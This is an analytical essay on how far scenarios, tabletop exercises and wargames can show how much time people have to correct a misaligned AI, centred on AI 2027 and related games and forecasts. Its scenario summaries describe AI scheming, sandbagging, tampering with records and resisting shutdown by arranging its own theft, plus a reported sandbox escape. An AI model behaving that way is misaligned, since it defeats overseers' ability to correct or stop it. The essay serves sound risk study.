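# What scenario exercises can and cannot establish about the time available to correct AI mistakes

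## Correction windows, scenarios and tabletop games

Scenario exercises are written stories and role-played games that trace how a crisis might unfold. Armed forces and emergency planners use them to think through events they cannot observe in advance, and people who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now use them too. Many of the AI exercises raise the question of how much time people have to correct a serious fault in an AI system once they discover it.

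In a typical case, a company relies on its most capable model for much of its research, including work on the next model. Staff find signs that the current model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. In a few weeks the next model will take over the work, and it may have the same goals and be better at pursuing them. Before the handover, staff can still shut down the current model, return to an older one and try again, but afterwards they may be unable to examine or stop the new model.

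In *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, a model called Agent-4 subverts its overseers while it prepares to shape its successor, Agent-5. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) summarises one of the story's two endings, in which the company learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. Real companies have so far faced milder versions of the choice of whether to stop a model. OpenAI decided against releasing its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

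### The timeline of a correction

Five moments matter in such a case.

1. The fault arises. Training gives the model a goal that nobody intended.
2. Signs appear, such as odd test results or a monitoring alert.
3. The evidence suffices to act. People with the authority to intervene now have good enough grounds for doing so.
4. Staff carry out the decision, for instance by switching the model off.
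5. The point of no return passes. After it, nobody can correct the fault.

The correction window, W, runs from when the evidence is sufficient until correction is no longer possible. The response time, R, is the time people need to decide, carry out the decision and repair the fault. Correction succeeds only if R ≤ W.

Both the start and the end of the correction window can move. The start depends on how much evidence people require before they act. Acting on weak evidence gives a company more time but leads to more false alarms, and waiting for near-certainty uses up days in debate about what the signs mean. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes an explicit rule on this that OpenAI adopted in August 2026. The company's monitoring tools should alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the teams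 cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation at once, even without proof of a fault.

The stages of a response to an AI mistake can differ enormously in length, so the time needed to stop a system doesn't show how long it will take to fix. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure leaves out the deliberation before the decision and the repair afterward. An actual stop can also take much longer. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports on an agent that had reached the internet from a training sandbox, an enclosed test environment. Repair can take longer still. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning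 (training by reward) while staff hardened the research environments and extended the monitoring. Even after that, the company's largest planned run stayed on hold while staff gathered more evidence of alignment.

Such a pause also delays the end of the correction window for the company's own models, because a successor cannot take over if nobody is training it, but it does not delay a rival's models.

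It is hard to determine when a correction window ends. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* describes one way developers could permanently lose control. Developers rely on AI systems to help them supervise AI systems, and they can count on that help only as long as they catch and fix uncooperative tendencies. If supervision falls too far behind, they lose the tools they need to catch up, and the loss of control becomes stable. On this account, the point of no return could pass on an ordinary day without anyone noticing.

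There may also be no single such point. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared definitions of "loss of control" and found that they differ on whether people can regain it. The International AI Safety Report describes a situation with no clear path to regaining control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. Stix and colleagues therefore grade cases by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. Their category of "bounded" loss of control covers events that people could still contain, potentially with great sacrifice. The time available to correct such events depends on how much people are willing to sacrifice. It might be six weeks if they will accept only small sacrifices and a year if they will accept ruinous ones.

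### A worked example

Here is an example of the condition with invented numbers. Suppose the fault arises on day 0, signs appear on day 20, the evidence is sufficient by day 34, and the successor takes over on day 76, which is the point of no return. The window is then 76 − 34 = 42 days. Managers need 5 days to decide, engineers need 2 days to carry out the decision, and the repair takes 28 days. The response time is therefore 35 days, so the company succeeds with 7 days to spare.

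Suppose the company's real executives play through the case in an exercise. They dispute the evidence, call in the lawyers and take 12 days of game time to decide instead of 5. The response time rises to 42 days, which eliminates the margin. The exercise gives some information about decision time, which the company could act on, but none about repair time or the length of the window. Nobody repaired a model, and the 28-day repair time and the handover date both came from the designer's briefing. If the repair really takes 60 days, the company fails however fast its executives decide. If the handover comes on day 60, the window shrinks to 26 days, which is shorter than the repair alone.

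Nuclear regulators face the same comparison. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, funded by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reviewed some of the technical groundwork for a method of analysing human error, including ways to determine the probability that an operator's task takes longer than the time available before something undesirable happens. In the notation used here, that is the probability that R > W. Using a probability matters because averages can mislead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that deciding and acting together take 7 days, and that the repair has a 70% chance of taking 14 days and a 30% chance of taking 63. The average response time is just under 36 days, which is inside a 42-day window, but the company still has a 30% chance of missing that window.

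### Written scenarios, tabletop exercises and wargames

In a written scenario, the writers choose all the events and dates, and what each character knows and decides. The story may branch into different endings, but they write those too. Professional scenario writers seldom present the result as a prediction. *Utopia or Oblivion?*, a report by Gartenstein-Ross and Urban on wargames and the study of the future, explains that practitioners speak of "futures" in the plural because they want to explore a range of possibilities. It describes a method from the futurist Edward Cornish that calls for five scenarios built on the same trends: one without surprises, one optimistic, one pessimistic, one disastrous and one in which society is transformed. The analyst then works out the conditions under which each would come about and assigns it a likelihood. A writer can also start from an outcome and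 work backwards to find steps that would lead to it. A scenario built that way will always reach the chosen outcome, so the fact that it does is not evidence that the outcome would happen.

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator presents an emergency and asks questions, and the participants discuss their roles and responses without deploying any equipment, according to a US National Institute of Standards and Technology definition reproduced by the Naval Postgraduate School. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) used one such exercise about AI, HAIWIRE, as a test case. Participants draw an AI incident at random, then a series of random complications, and say how they would respond to each.

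In a wargame, the players' decisions change what happens next. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* requires three elements: people make decisions, something creates friction (such as an opponent, scarce resources or poor information), and the players have to respond to the consequences of those decisions. The handbook also warns against confusing wargames with exercises that assess how well people follow their training and plans. Usage varies, however. Hogan and Brennen count most tabletop exercises as wargames, and an event called a tabletop exercise may well be one. For the correction window, the label matters less than whether decisions affect later events. If they do, an early pause can give the players more time and a late one can make them lose. Otherwise, the crisis follows the organisers' schedule whatever anyone proposes.

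### Who decides what happens next

Someone or something has to determine what a player's action brings about. Wargamers call this adjudication.

Under fixed rules, the designer decides the consequences in advance. A rule might be that an audit of a suspect model takes two turns, or that it finds a hidden fault on a die roll of four or more. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, published by CSIAC, a US defence information centre, justifies the random element by arguing that no model, however complicated, can account for every variable in a real operation.

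When a facilitator judges the outcome, there may be no such rule. The Naval Postgraduate School describes free *Kriegsspiel*, a form of wargame from after 1870, in which an umpire hears both sides' plans and decides which prevails, drawing on precedent, personal experience and debate. Many games combine rules with judgement. *Types of Wargame*, from Wargame Developments, explains that in a matrix game a player argues that something should happen and the facilitator or the players judge how likely it is. A die roll may then decide the outcome, unless the argument was so convincing that nobody wants to roll.

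Anyone can inspect a fixed rule after the game and replay the game with a different number, but the rule cannot handle a move that the designer never imagined. A facilitator can handle such a move, but the outcome then depends on what that facilitator believes about AI, and a colleague might have decided differently. With either method, players learn only how long the designer or facilitator thinks an audit of a misaligned model takes.

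The designers of a game usually choose how much time it covers. Hogan and Brennen built Snow Globe, software in which language models can play a wargame and adjudicate it. By default, they instruct the adjudicating model to turn the players' plans into an account of the next month, but they change the period to suit the game. In one test, the models played the leaders of two invented countries that both claimed a province, and each game consisted of a single move lasting one year. Hogan and Brennen ran it 20 times for each combination of personalities. Armed conflict broke out once when both leaders were told to avoid war, 4 times when only one was, and 14 times when both were told to put national aims first. They caution against trusting the raw probabilities, and take the runs to show that a leader's personality can affect the outcome. That reading is sensible, because comparing the settings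 shows something about how the game behaves, while the figure of 14 in 20 depends heavily on the model, the wording of its instructions and the year-long move. An AI game's estimate of the weeks available to correct a mistake would depend heavily on the same kinds of choices.

### Four strengths of claim

People draw conclusions of very different strength from these exercises. The weakest is that a course of events is conceivable. One scenario is enough to support this, provided that nothing already known rules it out. Such a conclusion is useful if planners had never considered the possibility, and NATO Allied Command Transformation lists the discovery of new factors and questions among the benefits of wargaming.

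A scenario shows that a course of events is coherent only if every step follows from what came before, given what the people involved know, want and are able to do. A scenario fails this test if a board votes to shut down a model before anyone has told the board about the fault. Games can expose such gaps better than a lone author can, because a player will usually object if the story has neglected their role.

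Showing that a course of events is likely also requires comparing it with all the other ways things could go, which a coherent story does not do. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a chance of about 11%, although no single step looks doubtful. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which uses wargames itself, says they are neither reproducible nor predictive and that nobody should use them alone to say which outcomes are probable. Claims about likelihood are also hard to check afterwards. Gartenstein-Ross and Urban give the example of US Defense Department wargames which reportedly indicated that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would succeed. If China invaded and failed, the games might still have been sound, because their warning could have prompted the measures that defeated the invasion.

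The strongest claim is that the window lasts a specific number of weeks. It requires a date for when the evidence becomes sufficient and another for the point of no return, and both dates need a better basis than the author's or designer's choice. The claim can be conditional, for example that people would have six weeks if events went as described. The author then doesn't have to show that the events are likely, but still needs a source for the six weeks. Written scenarios, single games, repeated games, controlled experiments and comparisons with real events supply different kinds of evidence. Each needs testing against all four claims, because an exercise that supports one claim may not support another.

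## Written scenarios: where the months in AI 2027 come from

In *AI 2027*, people have about two months between the discovery that an AI is misaligned and the arrival of a successor far better at deceiving them. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published the scenario in April 2025. They wrote the plot month by month and explained many of their choices in footnotes and appendices, so a reader can trace where the two months come from.

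### From the first signs to Agent-5

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company, and DeepCent, its invented Chinese rival. OpenBrain uses each of its models to help develop the next. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Together they make progress in AI algorithms about 50 times as fast as people would without AI, so a year's worth of progress takes about a week. This speedup, called the research speed multiplier, would be higher if the copies had more computing power for experiments.

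In AI 2027, Agent-4's training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and often couldn't distinguish honest claims from claims that only looked honest. As a result, Agent-4 does not share the goals in OpenBrain's written rules. It plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself.

Two kinds of evidence against Agent-4 emerge in September. When an older model, Agent-3, adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been trying to do them badly. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover while working on unrelated things. Each anomaly could have an innocent explanation, and the probes are prone to false alarms. The alignment researchers circulate a memo and ask the company to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. Executives hesitate, because the evidence is circumstantial and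 DeepCent is only two months behind.

In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times. The government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee, which hears both sides and holds the vote where the scenario branches.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the fault. Agent-4 finishes Agent-5, which OpenBrain deploys internally in November.

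This ending has no obvious point of no return. If people need a reason to act, the correction window closes in November, once Agent-5 is at work, because it knows what evidence would make the committee stop and makes sure that none appears. If they only need the ability to act, the window closes around the end of December. People could probably still switch Agent-5 off that month if they tried, and the narrator calls it probably the last in which they had a plausible chance of keeping control.

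In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but cuts off the shared memory that its copies use to coordinate. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who put the same questions to isolated copies of Agent-4 saved in different weeks and get contradictory answers. The researchers work out that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries about how AI models work internally, to use on Agent-5. OpenBrain then shuts it down. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, this evidence was enough for OpenBrain's leaders and would have been far more than enough for most people. People have about eight weeks to act before Agent-5 would be ready if the September memo is enough evidence for them, but perhaps only three or four if they also need the contradictory answers.

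The repair takes about three months, until January 2028. OpenBrain first builds Safer-1, which has to reason in English so that staff can read its thoughts. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot without someone noticing. It is weaker than Agent-4, with a multiplier of about 20 compared with 70. Staff then train many versions, read their reasoning to find out what went wrong, and change the training. This produces Safer-2, which is aligned and roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October.

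By December the company has lost its lead. It recovers because the President uses emergency powers to transfer other American companies' computing power to it, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%, and because American cyberattacks slow DeepCent. In April 2028 OpenBrain's researchers face a similar problem. They cannot be sure that the superintelligent Safer-4 is aligned, and some beg for more time. The company refuses because DeepCent is close behind. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, so the scenario does not show whether a fault could still have been corrected.

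### The choices that set the length

Several choices in the scenario determine how long people have, and the most important is that anyone catches Agent-4 at all. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that it is "very plausible that such scheming would not be caught". It notes that Agent-4 is already better than people at some of the relevant work, that it is unclear how hard a real company would look, and that Agent-4 might not need to lie or sabotage as much as it does in the story. If nobody catches Agent-4, the time for correction never begins, so the two months are the time available in a fairly fortunate case.

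How far DeepCent trails OpenBrain also matters. AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's competitors 3 to 9 months behind at the start of the story, in late 2025. DeepCent later narrows the gap to two months, partly because China steals an earlier OpenBrain model. Those who oppose stopping Agent-4 cite the two-month gap, first among the executives and later before the committee. If the gap had been a year, the same evidence might have persuaded both groups to stop Agent-4.

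The multiplier of 50 determines how quickly Agent-4 can finish its successor. *AI 2027* explains in a note that multipliers above about 25 require AI that is substantially better than the best human researchers at choosing experiments and learning from them. It calls its figures "highly uncertain estimates".

The two endings also differ in how a committee votes. If it has the same ten members in both, two of them voting differently is enough to change the result. The slowdown ending attributes the decision to public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment, but both are also present in the race ending. Nothing earlier in the plot determines the result. Writing both outcomes is a reasonable way to compare the two decisions, but it provides no evidence about how a real committee would vote.

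The slowdown ending also needs the repair to work within about three months. OpenBrain starts with around ten experienced alignment researchers on the project, then finds outsiders, vets them quickly and gets useful results from them almost at once. It even uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, on the assumption that staff can keep Agent-4 under control. A delay at any of these steps would lengthen the response time.

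### How the authors wrote the two endings

AI 2027 says its authors wrote forward from the present, one period at a time, asking what would happen next. They say they were not aiming at any particular ending, and they scrapped and restarted the draft many times. This process produced the race ending, which they considered the most plausible continuation.

The slowdown ending in *AI 2027* was written later and by a different method. According to an appendix, the writers started from the same branch point and wrote what they thought would most likely lead to people remaining in control. A footnote adds that this was harder because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting position. They also say that the ending is not a recommendation, although they do think slowing down was the better choice. Because they wrote the story towards a chosen outcome, the successful repair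 in it is not evidence of what would happen at real companies.

Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk, that the team spent a while trying to write a slowdown that would still end well if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment. They struggled to make it realistic, because a long pause required geopolitical assumptions they found hard to believe. This suggests that the repair in the story takes about three months at least partly because a year-long one would not have fitted the politics. Lifland also said that all the authors would agree that the people in the story could not be very confident of success.

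The failed attempts show that several people who had thought about the problem for more than a year could not find a believable route to a long pause with a rival close behind. Writers with different views about China or treaties might have found one.

*AI 2027* came with supplements on subjects such as computing power, when AI would automate coding, and how fast progress would be after that. According to Lifland, the team finished the work on computing power early and used it directly in the story. He says the forecast of later progress helped them space out the milestones, but otherwise served mainly to explain their reasoning. Making that progress twice as fast or twice as slow would have required a lot of rewriting, so they made few changes. The two months should therefore not be read as the output of a calculation.

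AI 2027 includes details that its writers did not consider likely. Lifland told AXRP that they tried to give their best guess on the big questions and then had to fill in specifics. As he remembered it, they gave the particular goals that the AIs develop a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. They thought 2027 was roughly the most likely single year for human-level AI to arrive, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

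Choosing likely events can also leave a story with too few surprises. Lifland gave the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance each month. A writer who always picks the most likely course will leave it out every time, yet the chance of at least one such event in two years is about 52% (1 − 0.97²⁴). Lifland thought the team had probably made this mistake. A war or a major accident in the autumn of 2027 could have greatly increased or reduced the time people had to correct Agent-4.

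### What happens if the numbers change

The simple calculations below show how much the window depends on these choices. They are illustrative and do not come from *AI 2027*.

AI 2027 dates events only by month. If staff catch Agent-4 in mid-September and OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 in mid-November, the interval is about eight weeks, though the text allows anything from under 5 weeks to almost 13. At a multiplier of 50, eight weeks contain 400 weeks of ordinary research, or nearly eight years. If Agent-5 needs the same amount of research at a different multiplier, m, the interval is 400/m weeks, or 40 weeks at a multiplier of 10.

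This assumes that everything speeds up equally, which is unlikely. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that training a model with Agent-4's design takes around three weeks on a large part of OpenBrain's computers. Suppose that Agent-5 also needs three weeks of training, and that better research does not shorten this time. The other five weeks then contain the equivalent of 250 weeks of ordinary research, and the interval is 3 + 250/m weeks.

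| Research speed multiplier | Weeks to Agent-5 if all the work speeds up | Weeks to Agent-5 if training always takes three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 28 |
| 25 | 16 | 13 |
| 50 | 8 | 8 |
| 100 | 4 | 5.5 |

In the story, about a month passes between the first evidence and the vote. At a multiplier of 10, the committee could deliberate for half a year and still vote before Agent-5 arrived. At 100, a month of deliberation would end just before Agent-5 arrived or slightly after. With the same members and evidence, the committee could succeed or fail depending on the multiplier, which the authors call highly uncertain.

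A lower multiplier on all research would delay Agent-5, but it would also delay Safer-2, because OpenBrain relies on AI for the repair too. The extra weeks would help most with work that moves at human speed anyway, such as hearing evidence and vetting outside researchers.

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain is no longer racing towards Agent-5, and DeepCent's progress sets the deadline for the repair instead. Suppose the repair takes three months and leaves OpenBrain at the capability level where it started, as it roughly does in the story. Suppose also that a two-month lead means DeepCent will reach Agent-4's level two months after the pause begins. OpenBrain then finishes the repair a month too late to keep its lead.

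| OpenBrain's lead when the pause begins | Position after a three-month repair |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months behind |
| 2 months (as in the story) | 1 month behind |
| 3 months | level |
| 6 months | 3 months ahead |
| 9 months | 6 months ahead |

AI 2027 begins with competitors 3 to 9 months behind OpenBrain. If DeepCent had stayed in that range, OpenBrain could have completed the whole repair without falling behind. Even the longest lead would be only just enough for a nine-month repair.

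"Two months behind" could mean that DeepCent is where OpenBrain was two months ago. In August 2027 DeepCent is moving more slowly, with a multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25. If OpenBrain averaged a multiplier of 20 over those two months, it made 40 months of ordinary progress, which would take DeepCent four months at a multiplier of 10. On this reading, a two-month lead is enough for a three-month repair, with a month to spare. Justifying a deadline by a rival's distance therefore also requires an estimate of the rival's speed.

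### A second scenario with closer rivals

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published Steven Veld's follow-up scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* It changes two assumptions. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind, and Agent-4 no longer accepts being shut down.

Evidence against Agent-4 builds up during September 2027, and researchers circulate their memo at the end of the month. By then Agent-4 has prepared for discovery. It handles much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity, and in early October it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it without anyone at OpenBrain noticing. Later that month the government has Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, test each other for misalignment. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, but the President decides that Agent-4 is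 more likely than not misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down.

The response takes about four weeks from the memo to the order, which is quick for a decision of this size. But it comes too late, because a copy of Agent-4 is stolen from the company within days of the memo and later spreads to computers around the world. By the end of the year, the United States has to bargain with it. If the theft is the point of no return, the time to correct the mistake lasts about a week at most, and the decision-makers don't know when it has run out.

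In his comments on the scenario, Kokotajlo acknowledges that this exposes a flaw in *AI 2027*. In the slowdown ending, Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down, but he thinks it would realistically find some way to resist. The flaw makes the ending less coherent as well as less likely, because Agent-4 has a motive to resist and controls much of the company's security, yet does almost nothing.

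Comparing the two stories cannot establish that closer rivals shorten the window by any particular amount, because Veld also made several smaller changes. Alignment is slightly easier, the government responds more competently, and AI is better at manipulating people. Veld also gave little weight to the extra pressure of a closer race, because OpenBrain was already devoting only 3% of its computing power to alignment in *AI 2027*. The additional competitors help in one respect, because one of them has an aligned model that the country can use instead of Agent-4. Veld attributes this partly to being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the project's team.

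Veld thought a treaty that holds and one that collapses into war were both plausible endings, and chose the first largely because it was easier to work out. Two earlier attempts at a different ending ran into problems, and the final version resembles the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Veld was unsure whether this reflected something about the world or a lack of imagination. Two scenarios from the same group that end alike should therefore not count as two independent pieces of evidence.

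### The dispute over the forecasts

The most detailed criticism of the scenario's technical basis concerns the timelines forecast, which estimates when AI will be able to do the coding work of a leading AI company. A separate takeoff forecast estimates how long it will then take to reach superintelligence. The eight weeks before Agent-5 fall within the takeoff, so criticism of the timelines forecast applies to them only indirectly.

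titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) examines the forecast's code and assumptions. Its author, a blogger and computational physicist, focuses on how the forecast extrapolates an AI model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model can complete with a given reliability. The forecasters gave a probability of about 40% to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction a, then n doublings take

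T + T(1 − a) + T(1 − a)² + … + T(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹ = T × [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ] / a.

The total time stays below T/a, however many doublings there are. With the forecasters' central values of T = 4.5 months and a = 0.1, the limit is 45 months. The curve therefore goes to infinity in under four years, whether AI can initially do 15-minute tasks or only tasks lasting a fraction of a second. According to titotal, a Reddit user changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for superhuman coding was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

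Other objections concern the research speed multiplier, which matters more for the correction window. titotal applied the forecast's formula for AI's effect on research speed to past years. The formula implied that progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools were making algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. titotal also drew six curves that arguably fit the available data, if there were good reasons to ignore some of the points. The curves' dates for superhuman coding ranged from less than a year away to never.

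Lifland and Kokotajlo replied under the critique, conceded several mistakes and awarded titotal $500. They agreed that a graph they had publicised did not represent their model well, and they dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve. But they still thought superhuman coding by 2027 was a serious possibility. They argued that important factors have no good data yet, and that a forecast that includes rough estimates of them is better than one that leaves them out. Lifland later accepted that the number of parameters set by judgement was a reason to distrust the forecasts.

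Others took positions in between. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the critique but argues that it sometimes demands too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of the critique, including the doubts about the accelerating curve, but argues that imperfect models are still useful. A commenter in the discussion with titotal suggested treating the forecast as a check that the authors' broader views did not contradict reasonable assumptions. This is probably the fairest reading, and it fits Lifland's account of how the team wrote the story. Such a check can show that a fast takeoff is not absurd, but many slower takeoffs would also pass it.

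A later date for superhuman coding would not by itself give people more time to correct a fault. Agent-5 could follow Agent-4 by eight weeks in 2032 just as it does in 2027. However, *AI 2027* says in a footnote that if superhuman coding came later than expected, progress afterwards would probably be slower too, because the difficulty of the earlier steps is evidence about the difficulty of the later ones.

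AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has since combined timelines and takeoff in a single rebuilt model, which puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model did. Much of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a simpler alternative with 8 parameters instead of 33. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives late 2032 as the median date for automating over 99% of AI research. In most runs, research output also rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035, even though the model leaves out some of the assumptions behind AI Futures Project's fastest forecasts.

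*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised the project's model again. Its preferred method starts from coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at leading companies. In a simplified version, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 when AI can replace the human coders. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. With Kokotajlo's lower bound for today's uplift, around 1.04, the same calculation gives almost nine doublings, or nearly four years. The method is easier to understand than the old one, but its result still depends on a quantity that nobody has measured well.

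The revision most relevant to the correction window is that *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes the time needed to train new models that use improved algorithms. The earlier model left this time out. Including it makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasters then adjust the results by judgement, and not always in the same direction. Brendan Halstead gives a 25% chance that hidden bottlenecks make the first part of the takeoff last at least six months, while Lifland expects a faster takeoff than the model does, mainly because AI will also automate hardware research and production. All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't cover a decision to pause, such as the committee's vote in the slowdown ending.

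### What the detail is good for

According to an appendix to *AI 2027*, the project would have lost much of its value if the authors had simply asserted that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find a way to win. Writing the story and running tabletop games forced them to decide what each side would do, which they say gave them a much better understanding of the situation.

AI 2027 describes some problems that a general warning about fast progress would probably miss. OpenBrain has put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity by the time anyone questions Agent-4's loyalty, so the people who may have to shut it down are relying on it to protect the systems they would use to do so. OpenBrain also starts looking for outside alignment experts only after the crisis has begun. A real company could check today whether it has either problem. Vetting outside experts in advance would help it respond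 faster, however much time it had.

The detail also makes the authors easier to correct. Lifland told AXRP that a concrete scenario gives other people a starting point, because they can say which events they think would or wouldn't happen. Veld did this with the shutdown of Agent-4, and Kokotajlo admitted the flaw. Kokotajlo also admitted that he hadn't previously thought carefully about whether two misaligned AIs might cooperate after one was stolen. titotal could test the timelines forecast because its authors had published their code. Readers can also compare the story's dated predictions with events. None of this requires the plot to be likely. Someone who thinks eight weeks is wrong can identify the assumption they reject, replace it and work out how long people would have instead.

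## Free-play games: how rules and roles shape the time players get

The AI Futures Project also turns its scenario into a game. People play the governments, companies and AIs, and their choices replace the ones the characters make in *AI 2027*. In these free-play games, players may try anything they can describe, and a facilitator decides what happens as a result. Nobody fixes the committee's vote or Agent-4's surrender in advance, so the games could in principle test both. But the organisers still choose the rules, the roles and the starting date, which strongly affect how long the players have to correct a misaligned AI.

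### How the exercise works

According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people, and the project has run it more than 30 times. Play starts in the scenario's April 2027. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that programs better than the best human engineers, and China has stolen its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The organisers start there because it is the last point where their story feels close to a robust prediction. After that, they expect governments to consider extreme moves, and they leave those decisions to the players.

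Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* in June 2025 that one of these games had changed how he thought about AI risk. Twelve people played for about five hours. Adler played the AI, and other players took roles such as the US President and a chief of staff. One man represented everyone working on AI safety.

Adler's first task was to roll dice for the AI's values, because the organisers believe that nobody yet knows how to make an AI behave as its developers want. The roll went badly for the humans. His AI wasn't evil, but it would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity if the two conflicted. The game then ran in 30-minute rounds, each representing a few months. Every round, the AI became more capable, at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, and better at training even more powerful AIs.

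In the version advertised by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance in *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and rules on contested actions, rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain.

Most games end with the development of superintelligence. In some, the governments do little and the leading company ends up with the power. AI Futures Project reports cyberattacks in every game, an invasion of Taiwan in some and a world war in a few. The AI follows human intentions in some games and not in others, but dice decide its goals, so the proportion of games with a misaligned AI mostly reflects the odds the organisers chose.

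### What sets the clock

The players control only part of the timeline of a correction.

| Part of the timeline | What determines it in the game |
|---|---|
| When the evidence is good enough to act on | How well the AI player hides, which tests the other players ask for, and what the facilitator lets those tests find |
| How long people take to decide | The players' discussion, which the rules convert into weeks or months |
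| How long the repair takes, and whether it works | The facilitator's ruling, sometimes with a die roll |
| When correction becomes impossible | The pace of AI progress in *AI 2027*, the AI player's moves and the facilitator's rulings |

The game comes closest to a measurement in the second row, because the players really do have to argue and decide. Even there, the rules for converting playing time into scenario time get in the way. In Montréal, a turn of about 30 minutes stands for one to three months. An organiser in Munich called Parzival, in *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, announced turns of about 10 minutes, each standing for one month. Suppose that strong evidence against the AI emerges two months before its successor takes over, roughly as in *AI 2027*. The players then have this long to respond:

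| Rule | Playing time | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes for one month | 60 minutes | 2 |
| 30 minutes for three months | 20 minutes | less than 1 |
| 10 minutes for one month | 20 minutes | 2 |

With three-month turns, the fault could be discovered and become impossible to correct before the players finish a single turn. A 15-minute argument about whether to shut the AI down takes about two weeks of scenario time under the slowest rule and more than six weeks under the other two, but these figures don't show how long a real board would argue.

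Because the game starts with the superhuman coder, players also cannot prepare early, for example by vetting outside experts a year ahead. The Montréal version moves the start to January 2028 but still begins with an AI that codes as well as the company's best engineers.

The AI players can also give the humans more time. In one of the project's games, all the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to build superintelligence because they didn't think they could control it. In another, the Western AI was aligned, but the players in human roles didn't know that and took it as a sign of misalignment when the AI held back its abilities. The AI's player explained after the game that it had been trying to ensure a smooth transition. Both decisions gave the humans extra time, but other people playing the AIs might have moved faster.

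### Two games with opposite results

Thomas Kwa played in two of the AI Futures Project's games, and different governments were cautious and competent in each. The first resembled "Plan A" from *AI 2040*, a scenario the project published in July 2026 in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In this game, the US government was more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause worked, and the humans won easily.

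In the other game, "Optimal China", China was the worried and competent actor. It regarded both a catastrophe and American dominance in AI as unacceptable. Everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

Kwa attributed the difference largely to bargaining power. If talks fail in the Plan A game, the United States can keep racing, probably win, and accept some risk of AI takeover, so China welcomes almost any deal that gives it a share in the future. In the Optimal China game, China had less computing power and fewer friends, and it had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that did not care about AI takeover. Even trading partners such as Brazil were afraid to support its counterproposal.

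China was also short of time. The game began about nine months before superintelligence, which is three to nine turns under the Montréal rule. In those turns China had to build a coalition, negotiate a treaty and get the Americans to stop. If the game had started three years earlier, China might have been able to close some of the gap in computing power first.

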